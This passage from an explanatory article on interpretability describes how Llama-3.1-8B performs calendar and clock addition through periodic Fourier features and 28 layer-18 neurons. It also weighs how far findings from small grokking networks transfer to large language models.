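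They then used the probes to change the model's answers. For four months after March, the total is 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is July. To make the model answer June instead, they changed the total to 6 by setting each circle to the angle for 6, which is 0° for period 2, 72° for period 5 and 216° for period 10. On average, this shifted probability to the intended answer in every task, although they had trained the probes only on addition.

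Steering shows that the model uses these directions to produce its answer, which the probes alone could not show. But Feucht and colleagues had to set the circles to ten times their usual radius, a state the model is unlikely to enter by itself. Steering also worked well on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January". The Fourier features at layer 18 may therefore be only part of what later layers use.

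### The 28 neurons

In the last part of the study, Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that compute the sum. Each neuron has an output vector, a row of weights that determines what it writes to the residual stream. They selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the directions that hold the answer. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. Of these, 16 were also selected for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Only one neuron selected for hours was not among the 28.

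Removing neurons changed accuracy as follows, with calendar questions limited to one full cycle:

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Without the rest of the layer's neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to performance on the tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so the model has other ways to get an answer. With only these neurons left in the layer, most of the new addition errors involved large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

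The neurons fall into groups by period. Those that respond to the sum with period 5, for instance, also write to the directions for period 5. Within a group, the outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, and the period-5 arrow points to the angle for 2, the remainder after division by 5. Individual neurons look like the rules of Nikankin and colleagues, but they are more organised than a bag of heuristics because they work together as a method based on angles requires.

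Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing them made the model give more probability to the neighbours of the correct answer, such as the month before or after it.

These neurons are also relevant to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and Llama's gated neurons can do that directly. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a reading taken mainly from the starting hour by one taken mainly from the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the first reading responds to hours that are multiples of 5, and the second to numbers that leave a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product should therefore be large for 15:00 plus six hours, whose total is 21.

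That looks like a building block for the Clock, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the products add up to the trigonometric identities. The other 11 neurons don't divide the inputs this way, and in ordinary addition none of the neurons do. How later layers then turn 14 into February is also unexplained.

### What transferred at each level

On present evidence, the training signature of grokking, in which a later mechanism replaces memorisation, has not transferred to large language models. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000 and found that its arithmetic neurons accumulated gradually, with no sign that a later mechanism replaced an earlier one. But they started at the earliest checkpoint where the model had good accuracy, so they would have missed a sudden change before it.

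The functional role of the MLP neurons has transferred, at least to GPT-J and Llama. In the small networks, these neurons respond periodically to the inputs and raise the logits of a periodic set of answers. Both large models have such neurons, and removing the 28 found in Llama greatly reduces its accuracy.

The format has transferred most widely. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight shared the same 63 strongest frequencies, which was not true of randomly chosen tokens. The frequencies vary less among these large models than among small networks trained on modular addition, which learn different frequencies each time they are retrained. This is probably because every frequency suits modular addition equally well when the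 modulus is prime, whereas text written in base 10 favours periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

Whether the algorithm transfers depends on how finely it is described. The general method of scoring answers on several circles and combining the scores has transferred to GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding angles with the Clock's identities has not been ruled out, but nobody in these studies has isolated that step in a large model. When Llama-3.1-8B adds months, it computes an ordinary sum first, even though the task calls for modular addition and the model has a circle of months. This contradicts the most natural prediction from the small networks, that the model would add modulo 12 on that circle.

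It is uncertain how far any of this extends to other models. Some models split numbers into single digits, so they need extra steps to combine them. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that multiplication errors also differ between model families. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size stayed at chance, though they were also much less accurate overall.

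There is even less evidence for larger models. Nikankin and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter Llama in their study of heuristics, and Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors they analysed in GPT-4 were multiples of 10, which is expected if a separate process produces the last digit. Neither result tests for the Clock. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists outside Llama-3.1-8B, so it is an open question whether a larger model also computes 14 before it reaches February.
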